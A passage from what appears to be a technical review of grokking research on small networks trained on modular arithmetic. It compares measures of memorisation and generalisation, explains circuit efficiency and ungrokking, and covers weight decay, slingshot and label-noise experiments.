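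Eichin and colleagues accept the broad outline of the three stages but describe the last one differently. In their account, the middle layers build a useful representation after memorisation, and generalisation jumps when the input embedding and the decoder align with it. They tested this by moving layers between networks. A new network given the trained network's attention layer and first linear layer, with random weights elsewhere, generalised within 200 steps and skipped the usual memorisation phase. Putting the trained network's outer layers into copies from earlier in training also improved those copies' predictions, while other combinations made them worse.

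The first transplant is good evidence that the middle layers hold a reusable part of the generalising circuit. The second does not show whether alignment or cleanup causes the jump, because the outer layers of the finished network have aligned with the middle layers but have also had time to lose memorised answers through weight decay. The contribution scores alone are not enough to identify the cause, as Eichin and colleagues say that they did not design the method to give causal explanations.

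### Distances between groups of examples

A measure that works during training has to use what is available at the time. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a ratio of distances, computed on the representations of held-out examples just before the last layer:

ILDR = mean squared distance between group centres / mean squared distance of examples from their own centre

Each group contains the examples with the same correct answer. The ratio rises when groups move apart or become more compact. Golwala uses the ratio at step 3,000 as a baseline and raises a flag when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times that value. This method can be used during training without knowing the algorithm the network learns, but it requires the labels of the held-out examples.

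On multiplication modulo 97, the ILDR flag came before 95% test accuracy in all eight runs, by 950 steps on average with a standard deviation of 250. A flag based on a falling weight norm came about 450 steps after 95% accuracy. On permutations of five objects, however, the ILDR flag came at step 5,400 and the weight-norm flag at step 7,600, both long before the network reached 95% accuracy at step 20,200.

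These lead times are shorter than they appear, because 95% accuracy comes near the end of the jump. Golwala checked five runs 200 steps after the flag. Test accuracy was already between 31% and 37% in three of them, and was 7% and 99% in the other two. In these runs the flag seems to mark roughly the start of the jump, which would place it near the beginning of cleanup in the three-stage account, and it does not show when circuit formation starts.

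How early the flag comes also depends on the delay. With 20% of the multiplication table used for training, the flag came 3,400 steps before 95% accuracy. With 40% it came 500 steps after, and with 50% it came at the same time. Golwala notes that the flag does not predict how long full generalisation will take.

### The compressed size of the network

Memorised examples take more space to store than a short rule. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) bases a measurement on this difference by compressing the network's weights like a computer file. Ordinary compression hardly shrinks the weights, because they contain so much random detail left over from initialisation and training. The researchers therefore first rounded the weights and replaced the weight matrices with simpler ones, searching for the version that compressed best without changing the loss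 by more than a set amount. They used the size of the compressed file as their estimate of the network's complexity.

The complexity measure was applied to networks trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks that generalised, complexity rose during memorisation, peaked, and then fell as test accuracy improved. In networks without regularisation, complexity generally stayed high and test accuracy never rose. The peak gives a boundary between memorising and generalising that does not depend on key frequencies. But complexity rises and falls only once, so it does not separate circuit formation from cleanup.

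The result depends on how the researchers simplify the network. Compressing the raw weights gave an almost flat curve, and rounding alone did not reveal the rise and fall in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. The clearest curves come from networks trained with an extra penalty that favours simpler weight matrices. The compression method exploits that same simplicity, so some of the fall is a direct effect of the penalty. The main experiments also allowed the loss to change by 1, which is fairly large. A network with a loss of 1 typically gives the right answer a probability of only about 37%.

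DeMoss and colleagues argue that complexity explains grokking better than the parameter norm does, because a network with small weights can still store fine detail in them. Their measurements fit this idea. They also calculated a theoretical upper limit on the test error from each network's complexity, but every limit was too loose to rule out complete failure on new data.

### Early signs in the loss curve

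Notsawo and colleagues tried to predict grokking from the start of training. They noticed that the training loss tended to oscillate in networks that later generalised. To measure the oscillation, they removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of the loss curve and calculated the energy of what remained. They mapped this energy across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and the map looked similar to that of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps.

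This requires no knowledge of the algorithm and very little training. However, the oscillations indicate only whether a network is likely to generalise, not when any of the stages occurs. In the example above, the network had memorised its data by step 300, so the 400-step window covers all of memorisation and little else. Notsawo and colleagues also counted every successful run as grokking, including those with no long delay. Their signal may therefore identify settings in which a network learns well, rather than settings that produce three stages.

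Forecasting when a network will generalise is harder. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses a measure that falls when a few patterns come to dominate a network's internal structure. Generalisation followed once the measure fell below a threshold, which varied by less than 3% between runs that differed only in their random start. The paper proposes calibrating this threshold in a short pilot run, then using a formula to predict when generalisation will occur. A similar indicator developed for *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) failed when the researchers tried to confirm it, which is a reason for caution.

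### A solution extracted from memorising networks

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) most directly challenges the order of the stages. Swaroop trained a network with one layer of 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97. All the training answers were correct in some runs, and 5% to 30% were deliberately wrong in others. Swaroop saved a copy of the network when training accuracy first reached 99% and another at the end, and repeated each run with 15 random starts.

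Every neuron in this network has three lists of 97 weights: one for the possible values of a, one for b and one for the answer. In the finished networks trained on correct data, nearly all neurons had the same wave frequency in all three lists. The input weights were close to square waves, which switch between two levels. The phase, or position, of the output wave was the sum of the two input phases. As a result, each neuron favours answers near a + b on its own circle, and together the neurons identify the exact answer.

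Swaroop then used this pattern to rebuild the networks without further training. For each neuron, the procedure takes the strongest frequency from the weights for a, and one phase from each of the three lists. It replaces the input weights with perfect square waves and the output weights with perfect cosines, gives all the waves the same height, and sets the biases (constants added to each neuron's total) to zero.

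Rebuilding the networks raised their scores on unseen pairs from 0.40% to 95.8% for those trained to the end with 30% wrong answers, and from 0.00% to 85.2% for those that had only just memorised correct data. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network already encoded during memorisation.

The original score of 0.00% is lower than the 1% expected from guessing, likely because, for any given a, each answer is right for exactly one b. The answers that appeared with a in training are therefore all wrong for a new b, and memorisation can make the right answer less probable if it leads the network to favour them.

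The rebuilding procedure supplies a large part of the solution. In a follow-up with three random starts, none of the ReLU neurons had a clear wave pattern when the network had just memorised its data. Their average periodicity score was 2.57, which is within the range for random numbers (2 to 3). The strongest frequency was the same in all three lists for only 16% of neurons, yet the procedure imposes one frequency on all of them. Making the wave heights equal also helps. When Swaroop kept the heights and biases that the memorising networks had learned, the rebuilt score fell from 85% to 55%.

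A network of this form needs no training. Swaroop built one from scratch with 256 neurons, random input phases, and output phases set to their sum, and it scored 98.5%. The relation between the phases is therefore the essential thing to copy from the original when rebuilding a network.

**How much the weights contain.** The memorising networks contain that relation, at least approximately. When Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, the result scored about 1%, so the procedure cannot create the solution by itself. The roughly 41 neurons with matching frequencies cannot account for the 85% either, because even a perfectly constructed network with 64 neurons scored only 44%. Many other neurons must carry a weak trace of the relation, which becomes useful when the procedure cleans up their waves and adds their contributions.

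The trace was stronger in networks whose neurons square their total instead of applying ReLU. The procedure recovered 100% accuracy from copies of these networks that had just memorised the training set. In networks that use tanh, it recovered only about 1%, even when they had finished training and were 99.6% accurate. The procedure detects only one version of the rule, so a poor result does not prove that a network lacks the rule.

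The evidence supports the view that circuit formation starts early, during memorisation. It does not show that a nearly complete generalising circuit existed by then, because a circuit has to carry out its computation within the network, and these networks had not yet developed clear waves or suitable wave heights. By the end of training with correct data, about 233 of the 256 neurons had clear waves, so "sharpening" understates the change.

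This also reduces the apparent conflict with Nanda and colleagues, who found that the key frequencies were useless during memorisation. Their restricted loss tests whether the network's own output works at those frequencies. That output can fail even when the weights contain enough information to build something that works, which is what Swaroop's procedure tests.

The runs with wrong answers make a stronger case for hidden circuits. In the final copies of these networks, some neurons did have clear waves and followed the phase relation almost exactly, although the networks as a whole failed on new pairs. Even at the highest noise level, 70% of the training answers followed the rule. A control network trained on entirely random answers would show whether memorisation alone can produce the phase relation.

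### What each measure can date

| Measure | What it can date | Does it need hindsight? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | Growth of the generalising circuit and declining reliance on memorisation | Yes, unless the rule's pattern in the output is known in advance |
| Weight-decay pulses | The point at which weight decay begins to set the pace of generalisation | Yes, they need a completed run for comparison |
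| Accuracy thresholds | The end of memorisation, and the start and end of the jump | No |
| Critical dimension | Gradual improvement of the encoder, with no clear boundaries | No |
| ExPLAIND contributions | Periods in which each layer has most influence | Partly: they need weights saved during training, but not the algorithm |
| ILDR | Roughly the start of the jump, when the delay is long | No, but it needs labelled held-out examples |
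| Compressed size | The peak of memorisation | Slightly: a peak is clear only once the size has fallen |
| Early oscillations in the loss | No stage; only whether generalisation is likely | No, but they need other runs for comparison |
| Rebuilding with ideal waves | Whether a saved copy contains the phase relation | Partly: it needs the form of the algorithm, but not the run's final frequencies |

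## Experiments that change regularisation and the amount of data

Measurements of a single run can show when each stage happens, but not what causes it. In the three-stage account, weight decay drives both circuit formation and cleanup, so changing the decay should change the timing of these stages or prevent them. The amount of training data should matter too, because memorising more examples requires storing more information, while the rule behind them stays the same.

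### Removing or replacing weight decay

Nanda and colleagues repeated their experiment on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. The network memorised its training pairs but did not generalise. Excluded loss, which had risen during circuit formation in the original run, did not rise. This suggests that the generalising circuit did not form at all.

Networks generalised later with weaker weight decay and earlier with stronger weight decay. The researchers also replaced weight decay with two other forms of regularisation. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. They trained three networks at each of two dropout rates, 20% and 50%, and all six grokked. No network grokked with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares and tends to push many weights to zero.

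Nanda and colleagues suspect that adding by rotation requires a network to spread its computation over many neurons, which weight decay and dropout encourage and an L1 penalty discourages. They tried only three strengths of the penalty (1, 10 and 100), so a weaker one might have worked.

The networks trained with 20% dropout used eight or nine key frequencies, compared with five in the main network. The Gini coefficients of the dropout networks' embeddings were between 0.19 and 0.26, while one-layer networks with weight decay reached 0.62 to 0.80 on the same task. A steep rise in this coefficient was one of the signs of cleanup in the original run, but it seems to be specific to weight decay, since networks can generalise without such a rise.

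### Changing the amount of data

Nanda and colleagues then returned weight decay to its original strength and varied the share of the addition table used for training. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% they grokked, and more data shortened the delay before generalisation. With 60% or more they generalised without a delay. All the networks fitted their training pairs at about the same rate, so the amount of data had little effect on memorisation but affected how long the later stages took.

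The amount of data a network needs depends on the size of the table. For addition modulo 401, 5% of the table is about 8,000 pairs, twice as many as in the main experiment. Networks trained on 5% or 10% of this table memorised their training pairs but never generalised, while those trained on 20% or 30% generalised immediately. At 30%, none of the six strengths of weight decay tested delayed generalisation.

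They also trained transformers on three other tasks: adding five-digit numbers, continuing a repeated sequence of symbols, and picking out the one special symbol in a list. When the network received new random examples at every step, training loss and test loss fell together. When it saw only 700 sums, or 512 examples of either of the other tasks, it grokked. Even with unlimited examples, the loss fell in sudden drops. A circuit can therefore start working abruptly when there are no memorised answers to clear away, so cleanup may not explain every sudden improvement.

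### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues explain these results by comparing the efficiency of the memorising and generalising circuits. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. In their explanation, grokking requires that either circuit can fit the training data, that the generalising circuit is more efficient, and that it is slower to learn. The network therefore memorises first. Weight decay later shifts parameter norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one because the generalising circuit is more efficient.

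They used the simplified simulation described earlier, in which each circuit has an adjustable strength, to test whether these ingredients are enough. At equal strength, the memorising circuit has a parameter norm of 2 and the generalising circuit has a norm of 1. Each strength is the product of two numbers, and gradient descent changes one of them at a rate proportional to the other. The second number starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and at 0.005 for the generalising circuit, so the generalising circuit grows much more slowly.

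In this simulation, the memorising circuit quickly reduces the training loss. The generalising circuit doesn't grow noticeably until around step 2,500. It then takes over from the memorising circuit, and both test loss and the total parameter norm fall. When the researchers raised the cost of the generalising circuit from 1 to 4, it never grew, and test loss stayed high. When they let both circuits learn at the same speed, training loss and test loss fell together.

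The simulation also gives a more exact idea of cleanup. In a simple network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit with strength w then has a parameter norm of

w^(1/κ) × P

where P is its norm at a strength of 1. Varma and colleagues proved that if κ is at least 2, the lowest total loss gives all the strength to the more efficient circuit. If κ is less than 2, both circuits survive, with strengths proportional to

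P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. The generalising circuit has half the norm of the memorising one, so it should end up 2³ = 8 times as strong. In this case, cleanup weakens the memorising circuit but never removes it completely.

### The critical dataset size

A generalising circuit should be more efficient than a memorising one only if there is enough data. If a network gets a new training example right by applying the rule, its parameters don't have to change. If it has only memorised the earlier examples, it will probably get the new one wrong and need extra parameter norm to store the answer. Memorising therefore takes more parameter norm as the dataset grows, but applying the rule does not.

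Suppose that the rule needs a squared norm of 900 to produce a certain logit. Suppose also that memorising needs 0.9 per example for the same logit, with each example stored in separate weights so that the squared norms add up. The costs are equal when

0.9 × n = 900, so n = 1,000

Memorising 500 examples incurs a weight-decay penalty of 450, which is less than the penalty for the generalising circuit. Memorising 3,830 examples raises the penalty to 3,447, nearly four times that of the generalising circuit. Weight decay therefore favours memorising until the dataset reaches a critical size of 1,000 examples, and favours the generalising circuit beyond that.

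The strength of the weight decay does not affect this size. The total training loss multiplies each squared norm by α/2, so doubling α doubles both penalties, and they are still equal at 1,000 examples. Stronger decay may make the network switch sooner, but it should not change which circuit has the smaller penalty.

One result from Nanda and colleagues appears to conflict with this. For addition modulo 53, where 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs, their networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but did with a decay of 5. They suggest that such a small table is easy to memorise, so the network needs stronger weight decay to learn the rule. In terms of circuit efficiency, a better explanation is that the rule already needed smaller weights than memorisation, and the stronger decay let the network learn it before training stopped. Training the networks with a decay of 1 for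 much longer would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Four predictions and their results

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly with one-layer transformers for addition modulo 113.

Researchers predicted that memorising would require more parameter norm as the dataset grew, and that applying the rule would not. They trained networks on random labels to measure memorisation by itself. To measure the rule by itself, they used networks with large training sets and checked that waves like those in the rotation method made up over 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the weight decay, the dataset size and the random starting weights, then compared networks that produced similar logits. The memorising networks needed a larger norm for larger datasets, while the norm of the generalising networks did not depend on dataset size. But networks with different starting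 weights varied considerably, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some of the generalising ones.

**Ungrokking.** If a network that has learned the rule continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution, and the network should lose the rule. The researchers trained networks on the whole addition table until they were fully accurate, then continued training them on a small part of it and tested them on the remaining pairs. With small enough subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The change from high to low accuracy was sharp, as predicted. Ungrokking differs from the usual kind of forgetting, where training on a new task overwrites an old one, because the continued training included no new or conflicting examples.

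**Weight decay.** The final accuracy after ungrokking should not depend on the strength of the decay, because the critical dataset size does not. The curves of test accuracy against dataset size almost coincided for different decay strengths. In ungrokking experiments on nine other tasks, the transition point was independent of weight decay for most of the tasks.

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture and generalise only partly, which is called semi-grokking. The theory allows this but does not require it, since training could also settle on one circuit. The researchers trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended with partial generalisation, one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions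 of epochs before generalising fully.

Ungrokking is the strongest of these results, because the researchers predicted a surprising effect and then produced it by removing training data. The effect is hard to explain if weight decay always favours the general solution, or if a network keeps that solution once it has found it. The evidence from semi-grokking is weaker, because only a few runs showed it and some of those might have generalised fully with more training.

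The semi-grokking runs also change the interpretation of the earlier failures with 20% of the table. One network trained on only 1,532 pairs (12%) reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and 100% after 18 million. It had the same basic design and weight decay as the main network of Nanda and colleagues, who stopped training after 40,000 epochs. Their 20% datasets were therefore probably above the critical size, but the networks had too little time to train. Dataset size affects both which circuit ends up dominating and how long that takes, and it is easy to confuse the two effects in a short experiment.

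The critical size can also vary for the same task. Starting from random weights, a network needed about 2,000 examples to end with roughly 70% test accuracy, but after ungrokking, networks had the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

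They also looked for cleanup in one randomly chosen run by estimating how much each circuit contributed to the logit of the right answer. Test loss began to fall at around step 3,500 and kept falling after step 4,000, when the generalising circuit's contribution was shrinking. Growth of that circuit cannot easily explain this later improvement, which more likely came from removing the wrong answers that the memorising circuit supplied. The result fits the cleanup stage well, but the method tends to overestimate the generalising circuit's contribution and underestimate the memorising circuit's.

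### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to this explanation is that some networks grok without weight decay. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with weight decay set to zero. The network fitted its training set by around step 300 and began to generalise after about 100,000 steps.

Thilak and colleagues noticed a repeating cycle, which they call a slingshot, while training a network. After the network had fitted the training set, the weights of its last layer grew rapidly while its internal representations hardly changed. The training loss then spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, and the representations changed quickly while the last layer stopped growing. Without regularisation, grokking occurred almost exclusively at the start of a slingshot.

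Slingshots appeared with Adam and related optimisers, which divide each update by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. When gradients become tiny, this division can turn them into large steps. A small constant, epsilon, limits this effect. When the researchers raised epsilon, both slingshots and grokking disappeared, and at the highest value (10⁻⁵) the network had still not generalised after 500,000 steps. However, a larger epsilon also weakens the small updates that might have built the circuit gradually, so this result does not prove that slingshots cause grokking.

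Later experiments showed that slingshots are neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer networks with weight decay, and many of them grokked without slingshots. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* describes networks that had slingshots but never generalised. Slingshots may still help when there is no other regularisation.

Prieto and colleagues instead suggest that networks without weight decay often fail to generalise because the training loss is rounded to zero, as described earlier. They found that generalisation stopped when rounding began to affect a large share of the training examples. Computing the softmax with more precise 64-bit numbers delayed this point and allowed test accuracy to rise further.

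They then replaced softmax with a function called StableMax, which grows more slowly. Instead of e^x, it uses

s(x) = x + 1 if x is at least 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 30 and the other 112 answers have logits of 0. With softmax, the wrong answers together add about 10⁻¹¹ to a total of 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away, so the computed loss is exactly zero. With StableMax, the right answer has a probability of 31/(31 + 112), or 22%, so further training can still reduce the loss a lot.

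With this change, networks grokked on modular addition and other standard tasks without any regularisation, and their parameter norm rose substantially during grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports rising norms in networks that learned modular addition and subtraction without weight decay. Grokking therefore does not require the parameter norm to fall.

Prieto and colleagues also designed an optimiser that removes the part of each update that only scales up the logits. Networks trained with it generalised quickly, without a long period of overfitting. Much of the usual delay in these networks therefore came from updates that did little more than make existing answers more confident. This cause of the plateau is different from the slow replacement of one circuit by another, although both could occur in the same network.

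Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because it relies on weight decay. They suggest that some other pressure also favours efficient circuits, and that how quickly the network switches to them depends on the sum of this pressure and weight decay. This would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking but removing it does not always prevent grokking.

Gradient descent itself could favour efficient circuits, even without weight decay. The linear predictors studied by Soudry and colleagues drift towards the widest-margin solution, which gives the right answers the largest lead for a given parameter norm. This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. The total norm can grow throughout this process while the lead per unit of norm improves. The rising norms measured by Prieto and colleagues therefore rule out the idea that a network's norm must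 shrink for it to generalise, but not the idea that training favours efficient circuits. To test the second idea, researchers would have to measure the efficiency of each circuit in a network trained without weight decay.

### How much weight decay?

Increasing weight decay can shorten the time to generalisation in a very regular way. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) describes transformers that learned modular addition and multiplication together. They generalised on addition after about 98,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1, 45,000 with 0.2, 28,000 with 0.3 and 16,000 with 0.5, so doubling the decay roughly halved the time. The benefit shrank above 0.5, as a decay of 1.0 still required 13,000 steps. Without weight decay, these networks never generalised.

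Increasing weight decay can help a network generalise, but too much prevents it from learning. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found that, in a simple network without attention, raising the decay from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the time to generalise from 10,100 steps to 2,300, but at 0.3 or more the weights shrank almost to zero and accuracy stayed at chance. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found a similar pattern in a network with only 12,000 weights that learned addition modulo 10. The network grokked in 20% of runs with no decay, 27% with a decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0.

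The best weight decay can also differ greatly between training methods, so the same value isn't directly comparable across experiments. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the best value was 0.001 for a simple network trained with ordinary gradient descent and 5.0 for a transformer trained with AdamW, a 5,000-fold difference. Part of this difference comes from the learning rate, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. The best settings shrank the weights by 0.003% and 0.5% per step, still a more than 150-fold difference.

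Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, made a larger comparison. The study covered 384 combinations of task, network width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay, using simple networks for addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For these, Kataria fitted the formula

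time to generalise ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × (learning rate)^−0.50 × (weight decay)^−0.64

By this formula, doubling the training data makes generalisation about 4.1 times as fast. Doubling the weight decay makes it about 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as fast. The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time to generalise.

Kataria's formula is less reliable for small datasets, where the delay is longest. According to the formula, reducing the training set from 30% to 29% of the table should lengthen training by about 7%. Power and colleagues measured an increase of 40% to 50% for each percentage point removed in that range, though on a different task and with a transformer. Kataria's training sets ranged from 30% to 97% of the table, and many of these runs would have had little or no delay, so the formula mostly describes how fast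 networks learn when data is plentiful.

Kataria also reports a boundary near a weight decay of 1.0. Nearly all networks generalised at or above this value, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable below the boundary, however long training continues. But some networks below it did generalise. The multi-task transformers also needed almost 100,000 steps with a decay of 0.1, so a limit of 150,000 steps may explain some of the failures.

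Kataria tracked the parameter norm in a smaller sample of 20 runs. Fourteen had a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation, and in all 14 the norm fell during that delay, to a median of 0.42 times its earlier value. Networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. All these runs used weight decay, so they show only what usually accompanies grokking under weight decay.

### Model size and the speed of memorising

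Circuit efficiency explains which solution the network should end up with, but generalisation is delayed only if the network also memorises faster than it learns the rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this by changing the size of the network. They trained transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division and measured how long each took to generalise. They also trained networks of the same sizes on random labels that contained as much information as the division data, and measured how long these took to memorise.

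Small networks generalised without any delay, including some that should have been large enough to memorise the training set. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight. The training set for division modulo 113 contains about 43,000 bits if the answers are treated as random, so a network with roughly 55,000 weights should be able to store it. Networks somewhat larger than this still generalised at once, because they learned the rule faster than they memorised the answers.

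Larger networks memorised and generalised faster, but memorisation time fell more steeply. In one fit, memorising took about three times as long for each additional tenth of the network's capacity that the data filled. Above a certain size, the crossover size, networks memorised faster than they generalised. Across ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, the crossover size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which every run began to show a delay before generalising. The delay began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossover size, which therefore predicts the trend better than the exact size.

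Song and Ye then extrapolated their measurements to larger tables, which take longer to memorise. They predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would grok in every run. The prediction was roughly right, with five exceptions at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

These results support the claim that grokking depends on a difference in learning speed. They also show that not every overparameterised network has to memorise before it generalises. One weakness is that the time to generalise comes from ordinary training, when a network may also be memorising, so it does not measure the growth of the generalising circuit alone.

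### When the number of examples is not enough

Whether a network groks can depend on which examples it trains on as well as how many, but the critical dataset size counts all examples equally. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* tests the effect of changing how the table for addition modulo 97 is split into training and validation sets. The sums a + b and b + a have the same answer, and the researchers put each such pair on the same side of the split, so if 8 + 5 was in the training set, 5 + 8 was too. They kept the network, training settings and number of training examples the same as in a standard experiment. The network grokked with the standard random split, but with the symmetric split it memorised the training set and its validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs.

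The number of distinct sums in each split helps to explain the difference. If a + b and b + a count as the same sum, a random half of the table contains about 75% of the distinct sums, because each sum has two chances of being included. A symmetric half contains only about 50%. A random split would need just 29% of the table to cover 50% of the sums, and delays are already long at such fractions. The symmetric split may therefore give the network too little distinct information to learn the rule, or may make learning take much longer. This result is still compatible with a critical dataset size if that size is measured in distinct sums instead of table entries.

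The researchers explain both outcomes in terms of low-loss regions, the sets of weights for which the loss is below some threshold. The training and validation sets each have their own region. If the two regions overlap only partly, a network can enter the training region first and reach the overlap later, which is grokking. If they nearly coincide, a network that fits the training data will also generalise. The regions depend on the network and the data, while weight decay and the learning rate affect only the path training takes between them.

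One experiment used a series of nested datasets built from the function x^y modulo 1997, with x and y limited to progressively larger ranges. Networks were trained on each dataset with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and the results were sorted into four outcomes: immediate generalisation, grokking, memorisation only, and failure to learn even the training set. As the data grew, the memorisation-only outcome became rarer and eventually disappeared, while immediate generalisation became more common. Many networks also failed to learn the larger datasets.

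None of the combinations in these diagrams produced grokking. On this task, adding data moved networks directly from memorising to generalising, with no intermediate range where they memorised first and generalised later. The diagrams test the regions only indirectly, as these are too large to map, and a finer search might find some cases of delayed generalisation. Still, the results suggest that the three stages require a particular balance between network, data and training settings, and that adjusting weight decay alone may not be enough to produce it.

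## Experiments with wrong labels, which make the removal of memorisation visible

In an ordinary run, training accuracy stays at 100% after memorisation and does not reveal cleanup, because the stored answers and the rule agree on every training pair. Researchers can break this agreement by deliberately giving some training examples wrong answers, which is called label noise. If the training set lists 8 + 5 = 3 modulo 12, a network can match that label only by storing it, because the rule gives 1. Accuracy on the corrupted examples, scored against their wrong labels, is therefore a direct sign of memorisation.

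However, this method is biased, because networks are likely to keep wrong answers for longer than right ones. Once the rule works, losing a stored right answer barely raises the training loss, because the rule gives the same answer. Losing a stored wrong answer does raise it, because the network then fails that training example. A network may therefore have lost most of its stored right answers while its accuracy on corrupted examples is still high.

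### Sorting neurons by how periodic they are

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. The training set was half of the addition table, about 4,700 pairs. In their main example they replaced 35% of the training labels, about 1,650, with random ones. They used mean squared error instead of cross-entropy, and the target output was 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for every other.

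This network has no attention. Each neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b and squares the total, and squaring provides the products that addition by rotation requires. Suppose a neuron's weights follow waves of one frequency, with phases φ and ψ for the two inputs and, as in Swaroop's networks, φ + ψ for the output. Its contribution to the score of an answer c is then

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))² × cos(wc + φ + ψ)

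Multiplying this out gives several terms. One is ½cos(w(a+b−c)), the score that the rotation method needs, and the others all contain φ or ψ. If the phases are random, these other terms average out over many neurons while the useful one adds up. No single neuron computes the sum. The full solution needs about 49 frequencies, compared with five in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

Since the generalising solution consists of waves, Doshi and colleagues could sort neurons by how periodic their weights are. They used the inverse participation ratio, a measure from physics. For a list of 97 weights, a Fourier transform gives the sizes s₁ to s₉₇ of its wave components, and the ratio is

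IPR = Σ s⁴ / (Σ s²)²

If n components are equally large and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1/n, so it is 0.5 for two components and about 0.01 for all 97. Each neuron's score is the average ratio over its three lists of weights, for a, b and the answer.

In the network trained without regularisation, the scores fell into two groups. Doshi and colleagues then deleted neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic, accuracy on the corrupted examples fell steadily, while accuracy on test pairs and correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off at around 65%, the share of labels that were correct. When they started with the most periodic, test accuracy fell and accuracy on the corrupted examples stayed high. This is good evidence that the network's two circuits were in largely separate neurons.

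The separation is imperfect. In networks with little or no weight decay, the non-periodic neurons also cancel leftover terms from the periodic ones, so deleting the non-periodic neurons can raise or lower the test loss even when test accuracy does not change.

### From coexistence to full inversion

Doshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with many combinations of label noise, amounts of training data and weight decay, and sorted the results into phases. The table shows their main example, in which half of the data was used for training and 35% of labels were corrupted.

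| Weight decay | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Coexistence: the network knows the rule and keeps its wrong answers |
| 5 | Near 100% | Between 70% and 90% | Partial inversion: it keeps some wrong answers |
| 15 | Near 100% | About 65% | Full inversion: it keeps almost none |
| 20 | Falls to chance after reaching 100% | Falls to chance after reaching about 65% | Forgetting |

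"Inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. In these phases the network gives the true answer to corrupted examples, even though it was trained only on the wrong one. Networks memorised everything and did not generalise when the labels were very noisy or there was very little data. With plenty of data, partial inversion occurred even without regularisation.

On corrupted examples, the logits peak at both the true answer and the wrong label, and the relative height of the two peaks changes from phase to phase. The wrong label's peak is higher in coexistence, similar to the true answer's in partial inversion, and strongly suppressed in full inversion. The rule is therefore active on corrupted examples even when the wrong label has the higher logit.

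In the partially inverted network, deleting periodic neurons raised accuracy on the corrupted examples, because the rule had been overriding the stored answers. A network can therefore have low accuracy on corrupted examples and still store their answers.

Full inversion in the main example took a weight decay of 15, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 1 with the same optimiser. This makes sense if storing the wrong answers lowers the training loss, since the decay has to outweigh that benefit. As the decay increased, the non-periodic neurons almost disappeared and periodic ones took their place. Dropout had a similar effect.

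With batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output during training, the non-periodic neurons survived, but the network learned to give them smaller scaling factors than the periodic ones. A network can therefore reduce the influence of its memorising circuit without removing it.

### Does the test score depend on cleanup?

In the coexistence phase, a network generalises almost perfectly while keeping its memorised errors, so cleanup is not always necessary for high test accuracy. Doshi and colleagues report that regularised networks first grok in the usual way, reaching high training and test accuracy, and only later lose the memorised errors. Training accuracy then drops suddenly from 100% to the share of correctly labelled examples, which is 65% in the main example.

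In the original account, by contrast, the test score jumps during cleanup. At least three differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

Memorised wrong answers stay useful for longer than right ones, so the label noise itself may cause the delay between the jump and cleanup. The network could also have discarded its redundant memorised right answers during the jump, and accuracy on corrupted examples would not show this.

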